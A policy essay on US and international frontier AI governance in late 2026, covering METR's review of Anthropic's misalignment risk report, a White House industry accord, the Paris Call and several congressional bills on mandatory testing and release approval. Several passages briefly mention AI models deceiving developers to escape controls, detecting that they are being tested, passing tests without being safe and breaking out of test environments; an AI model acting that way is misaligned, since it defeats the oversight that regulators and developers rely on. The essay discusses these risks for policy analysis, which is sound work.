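On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims that their developer did not intend). METR agreed as its best guess, but mostly for a different reason.

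A developer can argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it is not capable of it, because safeguards would stop it, or because training has left it with no tendency to try. METR relied mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

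METR was reassured by the limits of current models' capabilities, but that reason will weaken as models improve. A company that relies on those limits has to show that they still hold for each new model. When they no longer hold, its argument must rest on safeguards and training, where METR found the evidence least convincing. The accord's first layer consists of the same kind of controls, and METR's doubts concern a company that scored near the top in studies of voluntary safety commitments.

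The review is also the best evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company that gives it access. METR told readers that the examples withheld from them made Anthropic's monitoring look worse. A confidential report to the board would have left the public with only Anthropic's version. But the arrangement has yet to face a harder test, because METR agreed that the risk was low and so gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw a model or delay a release.

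### The case for the accord

Supporters can point to the accord's speed. Trump and the companies signed it 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and if the companies meet their deadlines, each will have an outside auditor about three months after signing. New York's RAISE Act takes effect nine months after the governor signed its final version, and neither it nor California's SB 53 requires developers to hire an auditor. Congress offered no faster alternative, since a frontier AI bill failed to advance in the Senate on the day of the signing.

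The accord also binds rivals to the same promises at the same time. This partly addresses the concern about competition that led Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. At the White House, Huang described the developers as "moving together as one". But under the accord the evidence goes to six separate boards, so the companies cannot easily check on one another. Publishing the audits would let them do that and would also inform the public. The accord does not address the pace of development, where the pressure to compete is strongest, and it does not bind Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer.

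Some supporters value the accord as a first draft of a law. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Legislators could learn from a trial period which audits find real problems and how much the audits cost.

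Others like the accord because it is not a law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a positive step in many ways and a path towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. These supporters would count the accord a success if Congress never had to act, so their support is a poor guide to whether Congress will pass a law.

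### The case against it

Critics doubt that promises can change companies' behaviour while the incentives stay the same. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. A company that mainly wants to reassure the public has a reason to prefer an auditor who finds no faults, but having to pay for the damage its models cause would give it a reason to want those faults found.

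The accord could even do harm if it reassures people too much. Officials can cite it as a reason to delay legislating, and Trump still opposes federal legislation. A company could also advertise that it has an independent auditor without outsiders knowing what the auditor examined or found.

Trump defended self-policing on practical grounds, telling reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models". Outsiders do need the developer's help to understand a frontier model, but AISI, CAISI and METR have all found useful things once they had access. The difficulty is therefore a better argument for requiring companies to give access than for leaving them to check themselves.

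It is too early to say which side is right, because the first deadlines have not passed. Anthropic and OpenAI had let in outside evaluators before the White House set any dates, so the accord may not have caused either decision. Its effect will be easier to judge at Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, especially by whether their auditors are allowed to publish.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the signing of a similar declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as the Call's first signatories. The longer list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Call and the accord.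 The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, as Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports.

The Paris text goes further than the accord. The signatories promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. But they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked effective enforcement.

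Microsoft signed the Paris document but not the White House accord, and by December it wanted more than either offers. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) supports independent assessment by qualified outsiders, but argues that governments should also test the most advanced models themselves before release, and that the law should require those tests.

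## Bills in Congress for mandatory testing and release approval

Several members of Congress had already tried to pass the kind of law Microsoft was asking for. On 29 September, the day President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill for mandatory safety reviews of AI models. A Republican senator objected and blocked it, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). The Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote only if nobody objects, so the episode doesn't show how many senators supported the bill.

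Earlier that month, Senate negotiators had drafted a broader bill that would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections.

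The three serious proposals by early December were the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. None is law. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The Great American AI Act and its successor

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text that also covered workers, cybersecurity and research. The draft would have written CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, into law. CAISI would have licensed "independent verification organisations", private bodies that audit developers. Trahan's office argues in a FAQ (2026) that such bodies are more agile than a federal regulator.

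A developer that broke the rules would have paid $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That is no more than California's maximum. But the draft improved on California's definition of a reportable incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an incident did not have to cause death, injury or loss of property, so developers would have had to report some near misses. The draft left out one of California's categories, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls.

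On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's, and counts later substantial modifications towards the total (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). It places more duties on developers that spend more on AI.

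The July version provided for two kinds of outside check, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. An auditor would certify that a large developer follows its own safety framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether the framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The second check addresses the main weakness of California's law, which leaves the content of the framework to the company.

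The Commerce Department could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one that a company uses only internally. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would do this work.

### The three proposals in December

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills.

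| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Jacobs and Beyer, Democrats; Maloy, a Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal standard | The regulator, which must approve it before release | Safety standards that the government sets |
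| When the government can stop a release | When it finds the model dangerous | Until it grants approval | When the commerce secretary finds the model unacceptably dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, not in an intelligence agency or the Treasury. This would reverse the arrangement in Trump's June order, which lets the NSA director decide which models need special handling. Commerce would still need the intelligence agencies' help with classified tests, but it could get it without giving them control of releases.

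The SAFE AI Act, the most far-reaching of the bills, would have evaluators test models before a company uses them internally as well as before release. CAISI could also make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep meaningful human oversight of their research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their own successors without people.

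The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim could sue the developer for its losses, which might far exceed a fixed fine. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the bill will provide for safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and due process for companies.

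Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately. In the meantime, the government could halt a model without the standards and tests that should guide that decision. Officials were in much the same position in June, when they forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

### A duty to be tested and a duty to win approval

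The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing a model, whereas a testing requirement alone lets them release it unless someone stops them. Either rule can use the same tests, and the difference matters most when the regulator runs out of time or cannot decide.

American drug regulation has used both systems. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but she found the safety data inadequate and repeatedly sent the application back, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide was later found to have caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, few of them American. In 1962 Congress abolished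 the automatic deadline and required the agency's approval before a new drug could be sold.

Kelsey succeeded under the weaker rule because she was stubborn and the law let her ask for more data. A less determined official might have let the deadline pass. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the same weakness in a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the strength of such a rule depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

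The approval rule also had drawbacks. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year had fallen by more than half since 1962. Part of the fall had other causes, since new drugs also became rarer in Britain. But regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because approving a harmful product brings public anger, while few people notice the patients whom earlier approval would have helped. An AI regulator would have the same reason, although AI companies can complain about delays more effectively than patients can.

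### Deciding when the tests are inconclusive

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer of Heron, submits a new model, Osprey. The regulator wants to know whether Osprey could help a novice make a biological weapon. Osprey answers written questions well, as older models do, but a laboratory trial gives a mixed result. Officials think there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous.

They can release Osprey, hold it for a month while Larkfield adds safeguards, or test it for another two weeks before deciding. Assume that a month's delay costs Larkfield and its customers $500 million, a two-week delay costs half that, and the safeguards would remove the danger. The extra test would flag 80% of dangerous models, but also 10% of safe ones.

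If the test flags Osprey, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 2% to 14%, because 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 and 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098, and the first number is 14% of their sum. If the test clears the model, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Officials would then hold a flagged model for a month and release a cleared one. The average cost of each choice depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do:

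| Harm if Osprey is dangerous | Release now | Hold for a month | Test for two weeks, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | **$200 million** | $500 million | $347 million |
| $20 billion | $400 million | $500 million | **$387 million** |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | **$500 million** | $707 million |

The figures are invented, but they show why inconclusive tests are so hard to act on. With the same evidence, each of the three choices is best under a different estimate of the harm, and nobody can estimate the harm from a new model to within a factor of ten. In many cases, the outcome therefore depends on the law's default. Under the MONITOR Act, Osprey would wait until officials were satisfied. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk, and a 2% chance would probably not qualify. Under the SAFE AI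 Act, the outcome would depend on how the government wrote its standards.

Wrongly holding back a model is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. Officials can release a held model the next month, but a developer can withdraw a released model only if it is hosted, and only after it has done some damage. A regulator could therefore reasonably demand stronger evidence of safety for an open-weight release than for a hosted one, and let a hosted model whose safety is in doubt go to vetted customers first.

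### Whether the tests are good enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety depends on how people use a model and is not a property of the model itself. For example, a model that writes a polite email has no information about whether the sender will attach a virus to it. Testers who examine only the model can therefore miss a danger or report one that doesn't exist. Test results are even less reliable when a model can detect that it is being tested. If Congress required approval now, regulators would have to base expensive decisions on poor measurements, and companies might learn to pass the tests without making their models safer.

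This argument is convincing for harms like fraud, where the model adds little to what criminals can already do. It is weaker for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser, because the ability itself matters and testers can measure it fairly well. It is also weaker when a model breaks out of its test environment on its own, because the user is not to blame.

Testing also improves with practice, and a mandate would give testers more of it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill, would set up a testing programme partly to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later oversight. But the bill would also keep advanced systems off the market until they met its safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Energy Department, which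 runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would run the programme.

Those two aims are hard to reconcile. If a programme exists because officials do not yet know what to measure, it makes more sense to require tests first and add approval for particular dangers as the tests improve. The argument for requiring approval from the start is that models may become dangerous before good tests exist.

### Large firms and new entrants

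A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 10% of annual revenue at a company with $50 million, the minimum for coverage under the Great American AI Act draft, but 0.05% at one with $10 billion. Waiting for approval also hurts a start-up with one product more than a company with dozens.

European privacy law offers some evidence that well-meant rules can help big companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites before and after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% for European visitors. They mostly dropped smaller suppliers, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated.

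The privacy law covered companies of almost every size, whereas the AI bills cover a few developers that can afford enormous training runs. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would not need approval for the model. The FRONTIER Act's tiers also place the heaviest duties on the developers that spend the most. These limits protect most small companies, but not one trying to catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic. A regulator could help such a company by publishing its tests, meeting fixed deadlines and covering the cost of the evaluation.

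### Who the regulator works for

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A regulator needs experts, who mostly come from the companies it oversees and may hope to go back. The companies also track every detail of the rules, while the public mostly ignores them.

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on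 the results. The draft would also override some state laws.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already is. Anthropic replied that the bill reflected policies it had openly supported since June. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A high threshold has a legitimate purpose, since it would have protected Anthropic from an order like the one in June, but it would leave the government powerless in Osprey's case, where the evidence is unclear.

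Aviation shows both the danger of regulatory capture and the limits of capture as an argument against regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. A congressional inquiry blamed conflicts of interest, among other causes. But the agency could still ground the aircraft, and did so in the United States for 20 months. Without a regulator, Boeing and its customers would have made that decision themselves.

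Congress can make it harder for developers to capture their evaluators. Government evaluators, like those in the SAFE AI Act, don't depend on developers for fees, although those who work inside a company for years may come to share its views. The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied on private verifiers and, according to PolicyRisk's *HR 9925*, gave them broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess. It also exempted their reports from the Freedom of Information Act, so a lenient verifier would have faced little risk of lawsuits or press scrutiny.

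*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) praises the proposal to put independent monitors inside AI companies, but calls for the law to require them at every company.

### Open-weight models from abroad

An American law cannot stop a developer in Beijing from publishing an open-weight model. Critics conclude that approval rules would hold back American companies while dangerous abilities reached the public anyway. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include Chinese companies, but American courts would struggle to enforce an order against a company with no staff or property in the United States.

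The law could still reach American cloud companies that host such a model and businesses that build products on it. That would reduce ordinary use, though it would not stop a determined criminal with enough computing power. More importantly, the best American models have so far been months ahead of open-weight ones, so testing them gives defenders some warning even if foreign developers ignore the mandate. Long approval delays are harder to justify because they could use up part of that lead.

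### Whether states may go further

Only Congress, or an agency acting under a law Congress has passed, can override state law. A federal statute can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which stops them from adding anything. The Great American AI Act draft would have set a ceiling on state rules for frontier developers for three years, and critics attacked this part most. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying of the protection states already provide that the draft "turns it into a federal ceiling". A commission of House Democrats opposed the draft within hours.

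Supporters of a ceiling have a reasonable case. They complain that the strictest state sets the standard for everyone, and approval rules would strengthen that complaint because any state with its own rule could delay a release nationwide. Under the draft, state attorneys general would also have helped enforce the federal standard and could have seen developers' confidential reports.

The three-year limit was meant as a compromise, but AI can change a lot in that time. GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market three years before the draft appeared. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, opposed passing the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked the Senate for mandatory standards, compulsory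 independent audits and a federal floor.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act still would have barred new state laws on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The revised version would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte, who has long wanted federal law to replace state AI laws, has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. Views on state AI laws do not split strictly by party, however. Maloy, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, praised that bill for letting Utah and other states set their own safeguards.

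Federal approval can also weaken state law indirectly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that patients could not bring certain state claims over a medical device that federal regulators had approved, because the statute barred states from adding different requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over an approved drug, because the drug law had no such provision. If Congress requires approval for AI models, it will have to decide whether developers can still be sued over approved models. Otherwise companies will argue that approval settles whether a model was safe.

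### Free speech and model weights

A developer refused permission to publish a model's weights could argue that the government is restraining speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The argument comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, though the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

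Weights are harder to describe as speech. They are billions of numbers produced by a training program, and nobody reads them to learn what the author thinks. Researchers do study published weights, so a ban on publishing them would restrict some exchange of knowledge. But courts allow the government to regulate what software does. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech, but found that the order targeted its function. A rule against releasing models that can break into hospital computers could rest on the same reasoning, and would be legally safer than a rule that depended on the opinions in a model's output.

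Developers of hosted models keep their weights private, so they would have to make a different argument. They could claim that a model's answers are speech, or that customers have a right to receive them. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that a chatbot's output was speech.

If courts did treat a release as speech, an approval rule would need strict procedural limits. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, requires a censor to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal and carry the burden of proof. Putting that burden on the government would undermine the rule's main purpose, which is to make the developer show that its model is safe. A testing requirement would avoid most of this difficulty, though compulsory reports carry a smaller legal risk. In 2024 an appeals court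 blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation, but those reports concerned opinions. Results from testing a model's hacking ability are closer to the factual safety information that many industries must already disclose.

### Clear authority from Congress

When an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, the Supreme Court expects Congress to have granted it clearly. In the 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate cigarettes under its general power over drugs and devices, but the Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it the authority to do so. Congress granted that authority in 2009, and the agency now decides which new tobacco products may go on sale.

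The same principle makes it risky to base an AI licensing system on older export or defence production laws. A law like the MONITOR Act, which explicitly requires approval, would give the regulator a much stronger legal basis than the letter that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models.

A law can clearly give an agency power and still contain vague terms. Judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in 2024, so companies could ask a court to decide what "unacceptably dangerous" means. The Institute for Security and Technology points to delays under a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against infrastructure. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. Congress could avoid some of this delay by defining the most important terms itself, though an overly precise definition may not fit the next generation of models.

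When Congress delegates a decision to an agency, it must also give the agency a principle to follow. Courts usually accept broad principles, but the SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities would be new, and developers would probably argue that it lets officials set the industry's pace without enough guidance. Private verifiers raise a related problem. The Supreme Court has let agencies rely on private bodies that remain under the agency's control, so the Commerce Department should be able to overrule a verifier's judgment under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts.
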